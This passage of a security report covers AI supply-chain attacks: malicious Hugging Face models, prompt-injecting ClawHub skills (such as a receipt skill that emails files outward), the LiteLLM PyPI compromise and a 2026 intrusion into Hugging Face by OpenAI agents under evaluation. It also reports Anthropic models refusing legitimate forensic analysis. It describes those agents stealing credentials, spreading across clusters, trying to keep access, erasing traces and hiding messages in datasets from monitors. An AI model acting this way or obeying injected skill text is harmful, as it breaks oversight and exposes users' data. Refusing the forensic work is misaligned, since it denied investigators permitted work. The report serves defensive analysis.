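These figures measure possible exposure. A project may mention a model without loading it, and the model mentioned most often was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Some of the flagged models are probably harmless. The list includes a YOLO model with about 100 adaptations, and Protect AI's ModelScan is known to flag YOLO files for an ordinary function call. The study does not report any attacks.

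The researchers also analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 of the repositories to find common ways of using the models. None of the patterns they extracted included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin. When the code tested something before loading a model, it was usually something practical, such as whether the file was already on the disk. The method looks for frequent patterns, so it could have missed a few developers who verify their models, but the result is good evidence that such verification is rare.

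The study's estimate of unsafe loading is less convincing. It examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model and judged 553 of them unsafe. In 48 cases, the developer had turned on `trust_remote_code`, which is a clear risk. But the study also counted as unsafe any code that did not mention PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, which has been on by default since version 2.6. Whether such code is unsafe depends on the installed version of PyTorch.

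Few developers are likely to add these checks to every project. But the study found that many AI libraries download models through the same few Hugging Face functions. A warning in those functions would reach developers just before they use a flagged model, even if they never visit its page on the hub.

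## 2025 and 2026: the same weaknesses in tools and registries for AI agents

Developers choose which models to download, but an AI agent may install a tool by itself and then follow the instructions that come with it. By early 2026 there were registries for agents, and attackers were uploading hundreds of malicious add-ons to one of them, ClawHub, within weeks of its release.

### Connectors and skills

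A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to read a calendar or make a payment. A connector is a program that offers the model a set of operations, such as listing today's meetings. It carries out the operations the model requests and returns the results as text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, is a standard that lets developers write a connector once and use it with many agents. A connector often holds a password or token for the service it reaches, so anyone who can send it commands can use that account.

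*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes skills as packaged instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The main part of a skill is SKILL.md, a text file that explains in ordinary language how to do a task, and scripts may come with it. For example, a skill for sending invoices might specify where to find the customer list, which template to use, and when to run a script that adds up the hours.

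OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, gets its skills from the marketplace ClawHub. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor also use skills, and the company Vercel runs another marketplace, skills.sh. According to the security company Snyk (2026), a skill installed in OpenClaw can do everything the agent can, including running commands, reading and changing files, using stored passwords, and sending messages from the user's accounts.

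### How plain text can do harm

Unlike a malicious pickle file, which needs Python to call a function, a malicious skill can work without any code of its own, because the agent reads the skill's text as instructions and has the tools to carry them out.

Suppose a skill for sorting receipts tells the agent to first email the accounts folder to an outside address so that a service can check the format. A scanner looking for dangerous functions would find none. If the agent obeys, it sends the folder from the user's email account, and the email provider sees an ordinary message from a logged-in customer. Unit 42 explains that such a skill needs no conventional exploit, because nothing separates the skill's instructions from the agent's authority.

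The agent's model may refuse a request that looks odd, so attackers add prompt injection, which is text written to make a model do something its user did not ask for. Snyk found it in 91% of the malicious skills it confirmed. All of those skills also contained malicious code patterns, so attackers have mostly used prompt injection to get ordinary malware running, not to replace it.

Harmful instructions can also reach an agent through a skill whose author meant no harm. Snyk found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills fetched material that strangers could write, such as web pages or social media posts. An attacker who plants instructions there may gain control of the agent. Another 2.9% of skills fetched instructions or code from an outside address while running, so their authors could change what the skills did after a reviewer had approved them, even if users had pinned the skill's version. Removing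 a harmful skill may not be enough, because the skill can leave instructions in the files that serve as the agent's memory.

### ClawHub's first weeks

In early February 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub. Snyk found no security review or signing. More than 500 new skills were appearing each day, up from fewer than 50 in mid-January.

That month the security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 (11.9%) were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills had professional-looking descriptions with a "prerequisites" section, which contained instructions to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. The program was hosted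 on another website, so ClawHub held little more than the instructions to download it.

The attackers chose names much as the impostors on model hubs did. They published 111 supposed cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube tools and 29 skills with names similar to ClawHub's. Of the six malicious skills outside the campaign, three offered a fake login tool and two hid a backdoor in code that otherwise seemed to work. The sixth posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file to the skill's author.

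Koi gave ClawHub the full list and kept scanning. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. Some of the new ones posed as security scanners.

Snyk's audit, dated 5 February, covered 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. Its table lists 1,467 skills with any security flaw, such as a password the author carelessly left in the text, though Snyk called these "malicious payloads" in its headline. Snyk's software found at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%), and its reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. Eight of the 76 were still on ClawHub when Snyk published.

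The 534 flagged skills may include many false alarms. Snyk reports that its critical-level checks flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, but it had tuned those checks to avoid flagging popular skills. A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2%, which would produce roughly 80 false alarms among 3,984 skills.

Other audits from ClawHub's early months also differ widely. The research paper *ClawdPwned* assessed skills against a standard list of risks in language-model software. The security company Lakera counted only skills it could tie to ClawHavoc.

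| Audit | Skills examined | Counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| Lakera | 4,310, of which 221 in depth | 44 | 1.0% |

Unit 42 cites an even higher estimate, about 17%, from the security company Bitdefender. The auditors used different definitions, and ClawHub's contents changed from day to day. One campaign accounted for nearly all of Koi's first count, so an audit's result depends heavily on whether the auditors recognised that campaign and whether ClawHub had already removed the campaign's skills.

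Even Lakera's 1.0% is about 80 times the rate of malicious models that *Models Are Codes* found on Hugging Face in 2024, partly because ClawHub is much smaller. A few hundred automated uploads made up more than a tenth of ClawHub but would be a negligible share of three million models.

The 44 skills Lakera counted had at least 12,559 downloads, but Snyk says it does not assume that every malicious skill led to a break-in. These figures show hostile uploads to ClawHub on a large scale.

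### The checks that followed

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that by June, ClawHub was scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for known malware and also had a language model examine each skill. ClawHub ran its own language model as well. The registry accepted only certain file types, which excluded compiled programs and archives.

The rule on file types is an allowlist and, unlike the two scanners, does not depend on judging what a skill is for. Trail of Bits got hostile test skills past ClawHub's checks, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. An attacker can test a skill against a public scanner as often as necessary before uploading it. Later that month, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that stole data from Macs.

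Text is also hard to judge because whether an instruction is harmful can depend on the context. "Send the error logs to the support address" is routine if the address belongs to the user's employer and a leak if it does not, and a reviewer may not be able to tell which from the skill alone. Trail of Bits found that even official Anthropic skills for office documents contained behaviour that would look highly suspicious in a stranger's skill. The behaviour was probably meant to get around a restriction in the environment where the skills normally run.

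False alarms soon became a large part of the moderators' work. *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, written by OpenClaw's creator, reports that the team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in one month in spring 2026. Around 460 of these were appeals from people whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. These figures don't give the scanner's error rate, because people who publish malicious skills have less reason to appeal and many honest publishers may not bother.

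Trail of Bits advises organisations to keep agents that do sensitive work off public marketplaces and to offer staff a curated collection instead. This is an older solution, in which a person decides what to list. It suits a company that needs 50 skills, but it is impractical for a registry that receives 500 a day.

### Flaws in OpenClaw itself

OpenClaw also received 1,309 vulnerability reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical.

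Many of the rejected reports were about the agent running commands or add-ons containing code, which OpenClaw is designed to allow. The project's answer resembles Anyscale's defence of Ray. OpenClaw assumes one trusted person per agent, so people who share an agent also share its access to files and accounts. The maintainers wrote this assumption into their security policy, which gave them a consistent basis for closing reports. The 746 were therefore invalid by the project's own definition of a flaw, and someone who expected an agent to be safe to share might reach a different count.

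The maintainers did fix ordinary errors, including login flaws and ways for code to escape the sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs. The blogger jcmunera counted more than 40 fixes in the 13 February release alone.

Trail of Bits lists an audit of OpenClaw for September 2026. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's announcement, the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, with two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. They used AI to search for flaws, then reviewed the results themselves.

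Several findings concerned permissions. A limit on a user's first request could stop applying when the agent split the work into steps. A long-running task could keep access after the user withdrew it. In other cases, OpenClaw checked one resource and then acted on a different one, much as Diffusers had checked one set of files and loaded another.

The maintainers fixed every finding that called for action. The audit was part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and most of the programme's reports were still unfixed in November. OpenClaw was better placed to make fixes than many open-source projects because its creator works at OpenAI, which supports the project, and the Chinese technology company Tencent supplies full-time maintainers.

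ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, reports that the version of OpenClaw released in August had a new sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default. The same version moved passwords and keys into a protected store but did not encrypt them on disk.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Agents also depend on ordinary software packages, and an attacker who takes over a popular one can reach many agents at once. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Trend Micro recorded 3,408,615 downloads of it in one day. Many people install it without choosing to, because agent frameworks and MCP connectors include it as a dependency.

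On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, an attacker published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, and then 1.82.8. Both were published under the package's real name, so anyone who requested the latest version received them. The malicious code searched the machine for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the LiteLLM break-in to an access token exposed through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that the project's automated build system ran. Datadog Security Labs links the break-in to a group called TeamPCP, which had already attacked Trivy, the JavaScript registry npm and the security company Checkmarx. Three days after the LiteLLM break-in, the group also compromised telnyx, a Python package for telephone services.

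The malware was discovered because a mistake in it made it keep starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed, and an engineer at the company FutureSearch investigated. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) states that the company was the first to report the problem to PyPI. When someone reported the malware on LiteLLM's GitHub page, the owner's account closed the report as "not planned" and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attacker very probably controlled the owner's account too.

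Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* puts the quarantine at 11:25. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* gives about three hours. The shorter period is more likely because it comes from the package's maintainers and roughly matches BestHub's time. But the maintainers told everyone who had installed LiteLLM before 16:00 to check their machines. They and PyPI had deleted the packages by then, according to LiteLLM (2026).

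BestHub counts 46,996 downloads in those 46 minutes. At the daily rate Trend Micro reports, LiteLLM would normally have about 109,000 downloads in that time, so BestHub's figure is plausible if many users requested older versions. The number of people who lost secrets is unknown, but the case is a confirmed compromise because the attacker gained control of LiteLLM's releases and the malware ran on at least one machine, the one that crashed.

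Users' exposure depended largely on whether they pinned their packages to exact versions. LiteLLM's official container image pins its packages, so people who used it were safe, as were those who stayed on 1.82.6 or earlier. BestHub reports that 2,054 (88%) of the 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious version. Pinning protected users that morning from malicious code much worse than the old flaws that pinning can leave in a project for years.

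LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their credentials, hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate, and stopped releasing new versions until 30 March, when they had a build system whose parts were better separated. They also began signing their container images, although the attacker had tampered with the PyPI packages and not the images. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) notes that npm has supported signed build records since 2023 and PyPI since 2024. Because the attacker had bypassed LiteLLM's build system and uploaded the packages directly, installation software could have detected them by their missing build records, but only if it required such records.

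### What carries over from model hubs

ClawHub opened after years of attacks on model hubs and package registries, yet it started with few of the protections they had developed.

| Safeguard | Hugging Face | ClawHub and OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of publishers | Verified badge available to organisations | A week-old GitHub account, in the earliest rules on record |
| Scanning of uploads | Default | None in early February 2026, in place by June |
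| Limits on file types | Safer formats available, but pickle still permitted | Enforced by June 2026 |
| Signatures | Available through the OpenSSF scheme | None on ClawHub in February 2026, though Nvidia has applied the OpenSSF format to skills |
| Isolation while strangers' code runs | None when a user loads a model's custom code | Available, but off by default in August 2026 |
| A format that cannot give orders | Safetensors | None |

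The account rule did little to stop ClawHavoc, and the scanners came only after attackers had published hundreds of malicious skills. Within months, ClawHub became stricter than Hugging Face about file types. Strict rules were less disruptive for ClawHub because skills rarely need compiled programs, whereas Hugging Face would break thousands of older models if it banned pickle.

Hashes, signatures and pinning work on text as well as on weights, but here too the author may be the attacker.

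Skills have no equivalent of safetensors. A skill consists of instructions, so a format that excluded them would leave nothing to install. An allowlist of permitted sentences would also be impractical, because people can phrase the same request in endless ways.

Developers can instead restrict what the agent may do after reading the text. An agent that sorts receipts does not need to send email, and without that permission it could not carry out the malicious instruction in the earlier example. However, skills tend to request more access than they need, which Lakera found in 70.1% of cases. OpenClaw users can also connect OpenAI's Codex, whose Guardian feature checks each action before the agent takes it. Both approaches depend on the software applying permissions correctly at every step, and the September audit found several flaws in how OpenClaw did this.

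## 2024 to July 2026: hosting platforms that run strangers' code

Hosting platforms run other people's code on their own machines, whereas code from registries such as ClawHub and PyPI runs on users' machines. In April 2024 the security company Wiz showed that anyone who uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face could potentially reach other customers' data. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to enter Hugging Face's internal systems, partly by exploiting a weakness that Wiz had described two years earlier.

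### Why a hub runs what people upload

Visitors to a model hub want to try a model before they download it, so the hub has to load it for them, which is less safe than only storing files. Hugging Face's Inference API did this for models that visitors tested in the browser. Its Inference Endpoints service ran models on dedicated machines for customers who built products with those models. Users of Spaces supplied a Dockerfile, a set of instructions for building an application, and the platform built the application and ran it.

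Datasets need similar treatment, because a worker program has to open the files before the hub can show a few rows of a table or let people search it. Some datasets come with their own Python code for opening the files. Even a dataset without code can have a configuration file that specifies where the worker should find the data.

Hosted demonstrations spare visitors from loading a stranger's model on a laptop that stores their passwords, but they move the risk to a platform that holds many organisations' private files. Scanning did not remove that risk. Wiz found that Hugging Face would run a pickle model even if its own scanner had marked it as dangerous, because much of the community still used the format.

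### How tenant isolation should work

A hosting platform may run a hospital's private model and a stranger's model containing hidden code on the same machine to save money. Tenant isolation has to protect the hospital's model even though the stranger's code will run.

Platforms usually begin by sandboxing each customer's program in a container, which has its own files and normally cannot see other programs on the machine. Kubernetes distributes the containers across a cluster of machines called nodes. Containers on one node often share its operating system, so a flaw in that system, or a container with too many privileges, can let a customer's code escape its container.

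Narrow credentials limit the damage if that happens. A worker that prepares a preview only needs to read one dataset and save one result. If its credential permits nothing else, a thief gains little by stealing it. The platform can also keep the containers on a separate network, with no route to its databases or its employees' computers.

A good sandbox is not enough if the other two protections are missing. Cloud companies give each rented machine a metadata service, an internal address where software on the machine can request temporary credentials. If containers can reach that address, a stranger's code can get the machine's credentials without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox. Those credentials usually carry wider permissions than the container's own.

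### Wiz's model and application

Wiz's researchers copied GPT-2, an older language model, and changed it so that loading it would run their code. They uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model and sent it a question through the Inference API. When Hugging Face loaded the model, the researchers gained control of the container it ran in.

The container ran in a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud and could reach the metadata service. With the node's identity, the researchers could list what else was running in the cluster and obtain secrets that would have let them move further into it. Wiz describes this misconfiguration as fairly common on Amazon's service. Wiz had already used the same technique as a challenge in a public security competition.

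Wiz's accounts differ on how much access the researchers gained. A Wiz summary says they gained access to other customers' models, Spaces and datasets. The full article says they took over the shared service and could have gained that access, but it does not describe them opening any customer's files. The case was therefore a demonstration, though it took place on the live platform and involved real secrets.

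The researchers also tested Spaces. A running application was well isolated, so the researchers put their code in the instructions for building the application instead. The build ran in a different environment that could reach an internal registry where Hugging Face stored finished applications as container images. Many customers shared this registry, and the researchers had permission to download or overwrite every image in it. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with a hostile copy, and visitors would have had no reason to notice.

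Wiz recommended using a setting on Amazon's machines that limits how many network steps a reply from the metadata service can travel. The reply still reaches software running directly on the node, but not a container, which is one step further away. For the registry, Wiz recommended requiring a login even from internal systems and limiting what each system could do.

Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit. It had also begun using Wiz's products to find flaws and unsafe settings across its clusters, and had separated and strengthened the areas where models run. It considered banning pickle but kept supporting it with scans and warnings, a compromise it called a burden on its engineers. It did not rule out ending support later.

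In CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face*, Wiz's head of research, Shir Tamari, advised every company that runs users' models in a shared environment to look for weaknesses like Hugging Face's. Unit 42's researchers later took over a container on Google's Vertex AI in a similar way, but could access little from it.

### The Spaces incident of May 2024

A Space often needs passwords or keys, for example to send questions to a paid AI service. Hugging Face stores these as "secrets", separate from the public code. On 31 May 2024, less than two months after Wiz's article, Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) reported that the company had detected unauthorised access to the Spaces platform earlier that week. The company suspected that the intruder had read some of the secrets.

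Hugging Face cancelled some of its own access tokens that were among them and emailed the users concerned. It could not cancel keys for other companies' services, so it advised users to replace those. It also hired outside investigators and informed the police and data protection authorities.

Hugging Face announced several lasting changes. It removed the organisation-wide tokens that Lanyado had exploited the year before, which made it easier to trace who had done what, and introduced a key management service for Spaces secrets. Such a service keeps encryption keys apart from the data they unlock, so an intruder who copies the stored secrets cannot read them without the keys. It offers less protection against someone who controls a running application, because the application has to receive its secrets in readable form.

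Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion but only suspected that secrets had been stolen. Its notice did not explain how the intruder got in, and ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reported that the number of affected users was unconfirmed. There is no public evidence that the intrusion was connected to the weaknesses Wiz found, although the two were close in time.

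### A malicious dataset in July 2026

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that AI agents had broken into part of its production systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models, which it had been evaluating, were responsible (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026).

Hugging Face followed its first notice with a technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July 2026. The IT company noze summarises the report in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Investigators recovered a log of 17,613 actions, according to Hugging Face's replay of the incident.

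| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Preparing outside Hugging Face |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Gathering information |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over nodes and collecting credentials |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and removing traces |

Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the intruder was inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half of them. The intruder therefore probably got in around the start of Saturday 11 July.

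The intruder got in through a worker that processed datasets. The worker checked web addresses in a dataset's configuration against an allowlist, but it did not check paths to files on its own disk. A malicious dataset pointed to those files, and the worker read them as if they were data. The intruder obtained the worker's source code, passwords and tokens this way, without running any code.

Later the intruder exploited the way the worker filled in a template in the configuration, and ran its own code on the worker. The first notice had described both methods as ways to run code. The technical report corrected this, and Elastic, a security company that analysed the attack, also describes file theft first and code execution second. The difference matters for the repair because a sandbox that blocked all unfamiliar code would still have let the worker read out its own passwords.

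### From one worker to several clusters

The worker could reach the metadata service, as Wiz's model had in 2024. The intruder took the node's credentials from the metadata service, used them to impersonate the node and requested new tokens for other services. At 19:53 UTC on 11 July it started a container with access to the node's entire disk, which gave it full control of that machine. It then spread to eleven nodes, with copies that restarted themselves.

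At 21:23 the intruder used a key it had found to connect one of the captured nodes to the company's private network. At 22:43 it obtained a credential that gave it administrator access to several clusters. The credential belonged to a connector that the clusters shared, and someone had mistakenly put the connector's account in the administrators' group. In less than three hours, the intruder had used two badly protected credentials to get past most of the internal boundaries.

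The cluster's secrets included the key that Hugging Face used to sign internal identity tokens. With that key, the intruder could create valid tokens, so cancelling the stolen ones would not have been enough to shut it out. The next day it used another network key, meant for automated builds, to reach a private network of 181 enrolled devices. It also gained write access to some of the company's source code through an application connected to GitHub.

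Tailscale, whose software ran the private network, confirmed that the intruder had used a stolen key. It argued that identity-based login, network logs and safer default settings could have reduced the risk. Hugging Face had offered a similar identity-based login for customers' build systems since June, but its own network still accepted a stored key a month later.

The intruder often had to change its approach. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the recorded actions failed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes how the intruder rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. An automated intruder can make thousands of failed attempts over a weekend, so it is much more likely to find a rare configuration mistake.

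### What the intruder reached and what it left alone

Hugging Face identified five datasets that the intruder had opened. Their names and files suggested that they contained security test problems and solutions. Dubach calls them customer datasets and cautions that Hugging Face did not claim every file was a verified answer. Noze concludes that customer and partner data was unaffected, which is hard to reconcile with Dubach's description. Dubach's wording is safer, since noze also lists the five datasets as accessed.

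Besides reaching the five datasets, the intruder read an internal database, records of searches in the dataset service, a small number of source-code repositories, and many passwords and keys. According to noze, the database showed no changes, and network records ruled out bulk copying from it.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces. It checked the fingerprints of its published software packages and container images, and they matched the expected values. This match is stronger evidence than a general statement that nothing was wrong, provided the reference copies were clean. The intruder had opened a pull request to test the automated build system, but the review found no unauthorised changes to the code or the build process.

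The damage may have been limited partly because the intruder was not trying to cause any. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical report, told Forlini that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. The incident therefore does not show that Hugging Face's defences would have stopped an attacker with the same access from changing its models.

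### Detection and repair

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses language models to sort security alerts, and the company says that connecting several of these alerts revealed the break-in. However, according to the later report, several monitoring tools had produced warnings during the attack, but the system had not raised their priority enough or combined them in time. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

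One repair Hugging Face announced was a change to its alerting, so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend delayed the response, although the company did not say by how much.

The investigators then had to read thousands of encoded commands. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because their safety rules did not distinguish analysing an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it said would normally take days. Running the model itself also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send the stolen credentials to another company.

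A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators eventually recovered through careful decoding. If they had cancelled only the secrets found by the simple search, many stolen credentials could have remained usable.

Hugging Face closed both routes through the dataset worker, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened the rules on which containers its clusters may start. It also blocked containers across the cluster from reaching the metadata service. The company advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. Outside specialists joined the investigation, and the company informed the police.

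### Later corrections and discoveries

The intruder had launched the attack from Modal, another platform that runs customers' code. On 29 July Hugging Face corrected its account to say that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised, contrary to what early reports had suggested. One of Modal's customers had left a program open to the internet without a login. Tenant isolation can keep such a program away from other customers, but it does not stop an outsider from using the program's computing power and network connection.

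The intruder also used Hugging Face's public features, hiding messages in datasets on the hub and sending traffic through an open Space when the network blocked direct connections. Most monitoring tools could not distinguish this activity from normal use of public services.

In September, outside researchers published more evidence in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. They found chains of shortened web links left over from the attack and used them to reconstruct more than 80,000 pieces of code and data, some of which contained Hugging Face keys. The material also showed that the intruder had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages. The researchers say nobody had disclosed this search before.

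Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched what it had found in its own investigation and that it had cancelled the keys in July. It had known that the intruder used link shorteners, but it had not known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months. Cancelling the keys was therefore more useful than trying to find and delete every copy would have been.

### Did the probing begin in May?

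CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported on 16 September that OpenAI's agents had been active on Hugging Face two months before the break-in. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, had found that on 13 May the agents took over two user accounts and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. Pixel Magazine's *Agentes da OpenAI sondaram a Hugging Face em maio, dizem investigadores* (2026) reported that experts from the security company SentinelOne and the AI safety group Nightingale Collective reviewed the evidence and agreed that it looked like probing.

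There is good evidence of probing on that date, but it does not show that the July intrusion began in May. 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026) reports no sign that the files had led to a break-in, and says that neither the researchers nor OpenAI had found a link to the July attack. OpenAI said it had disclosed the May incident in its August report and had told Hugging Face privately about the newly found activity. The August report described the theft of one user's credentials to open a biology file, and the researchers thought the new activity went beyond that.

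Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the behaviour in May. Hugging Face might also have had a chance to examine how its servers handled malformed files, but it is unclear what its monitoring recorded at the time.

### The two routes compared

| Stage | Wiz's test of the Inference API, 2024 | Intrusion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | A private model in pickle format | A dataset with a malicious configuration |
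| First foothold | Container that ran models | Worker that processed datasets |
| Node credentials | Metadata service | Metadata service |
| Further access | Secrets stored in the cluster | Secrets stored in the cluster, a shared administrator account and network keys |
| Reach | Potentially other customers' models | Several clusters, an internal database, source code and five datasets |
| Level of harm | Demonstration | Confirmed compromise |

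The open metadata service is the clearest example of a weakness that came back. Wiz recommended blocking it in 2024, and Hugging Face said the problem was solved, but two years later containers could reach it again. Blocking it would have closed a well-known route but might not have stopped the intruder, who had already read passwords from the worker's disk and quickly switched methods when one failed.

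In both cases, the containers could also reach secrets, which let whoever controlled one container gain access to much more.

Several of the 2024 improvements seem to have covered only the service where someone had found the problem. Hugging Face had separated the areas where models ran, but the 2026 attack came through a dataset. It had introduced a key management service for Spaces secrets, but the key for signing internal identity tokens was still readable in a cluster's secrets. It had encouraged users to adopt tokens with narrow permissions, but its own shared connector had administrator permissions. The accounts of the 2026 attack do not mention the weakness in the container image registry, so that repair may have held, or the intruder may never have tested it.

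An outsider cannot tell whether Hugging Face never extended the metadata fix to the dataset workers or applied it and later undid it by mistake. In the first case, other platforms would have reason to search more widely after each discovery; in the second, to check regularly that old fixes still work. It is also impossible to know whether anyone used the dataset route unnoticed before July 2026. Hugging Face's technical report is unusually detailed, but it is the victim's account, and noze points out that no independent forensic report has confirmed it. More evidence may emerge, since 15 US state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident.

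### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion on 3 September 2026, seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia's infrastructure and engineering could help improve the platform's reliability and safety. He also promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's hardware.

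The announcement included no security measures or closing date for the purchase. Huang did not mention extending Nvidia's model signing to Hugging Face, for example. In November, Stokel-Walker reported that the purchase had added to questions about the hub's content policy, particularly its hosting of models whose makers had removed their safety limits. That dispute is about what people may publish and has little to do with how well the platform isolates the code it runs. As of early December 2026, no documented change to tenant isolation, scanning or access control had come from the purchase.

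## Whether safeguards came before or after harm

The Safetensors format existed well before anyone reported malicious models on the Hugging Face hub, so it is an exception to the common view that software makers add protection only after someone gets hurt. Hugging Face's metadata service does fit that view, because it was still open when an intruder used it, more than two years after Wiz warned the company.

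### The dates

The table gives the earliest date on record for each event. "Unknown" means that no public evidence settles the question.

| Weakness | First warning | First safeguard available | First reported hostile use | First confirmed compromise | Change of default | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle files that run code | January 2003 | September 2022 (safetensors) | February 2024 | By November 2024 (an insider at ByteDance) | January 2025 (PyTorch's loader) | No |
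| Stolen logins and tokens on Hugging Face | December 2023 | By 2024 (two-factor login) | May 2024 (suspected) | May 2026 | By May 2024 (narrow tokens) | No |
| Reused account names on Hugging Face | By 2024 | By March 2023 (version pinning) | Unknown | Unknown | None | No |
| No login on Ray | August 2023 | November 2025 (access token) | February 2024 | February 2024 | October 2026, for some clusters | No |
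| Weak isolation on Hugging Face | April 2024 | April 2024, for some services | July 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader | April 2025 | January 2025 (corrected version) | Unknown | Unknown | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Custom Python code in repositories | Unknown | Unknown (consent setting) | September 2026 | Unknown, but very likely by October 2026 | Before September 2026 | No |
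| Hostile chat templates | July 2025 | November 2026 (detection tool) | November 2026 | Unknown | None | No |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub | February 2026 | By June 2026 (scanning) | February 2026 | Unknown | By June 2026 | By June 2026 (file types) |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The 2003 warning about pickle was for Python programmers in general, and AI developers did not get their own until March 2021. The isolation row leaves out the Spaces break-in of May 2024 because Hugging Face never explained how the intruder got in. Bishop Fox gave its warning about Ray privately, three months before the public learned of it.

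### How long the gaps were

The number of months between two dates is

12 × (later year − earlier year) + (later month − earlier month)

which gives these results for pickle and for isolation:

- From safetensors to the first widely reported hostile uploads (September 2022 to February 2024): 12 × 2 + (2 − 9) = 17 months.
- From those uploads to PyTorch's new default (February 2024 to January 2025): 12 × 1 + (1 − 2) = 11 months.
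- From Wiz's warning to the intrusion (April 2024 to July 2026): 12 × 2 + (7 − 4) = 27 months.

The third result is accurate to about a week, since SC Magazine dates Wiz's article to 4 April and the intruder probably got in around 11 July.

A careful developer could therefore avoid malicious pickle files 17 months before the first widely reported uploads, if the models they wanted came in the new format. A developer who loaded PyTorch files with the default settings had no protection until 11 months after those uploads.

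Ray's users fared worse on both counts. Token login arrived 21 months after the earliest known cryptocurrency miner on a Ray cluster, and became the default for some users 32 months after that miner.

For custom code, by contrast, the safeguard came before the harm. When the fake Qwen2 campaign began, the Transformers library already required users' consent to run such code, and the attackers relied on people who had given it. The default did not prevent the harm because many legitimate models need the setting switched on.

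Six rows have dates for both hostile use and a change of default. The default changed after the first hostile use in four of them (pickle, Ray, isolation and ClawHub) and before it for custom code. For stolen logins, the dates are too close to tell which came first. The claim that safeguards follow harm therefore fits fairly well if it refers to when everyone gets them, but poorly if it refers to when they are invented.

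### How far to trust the dates

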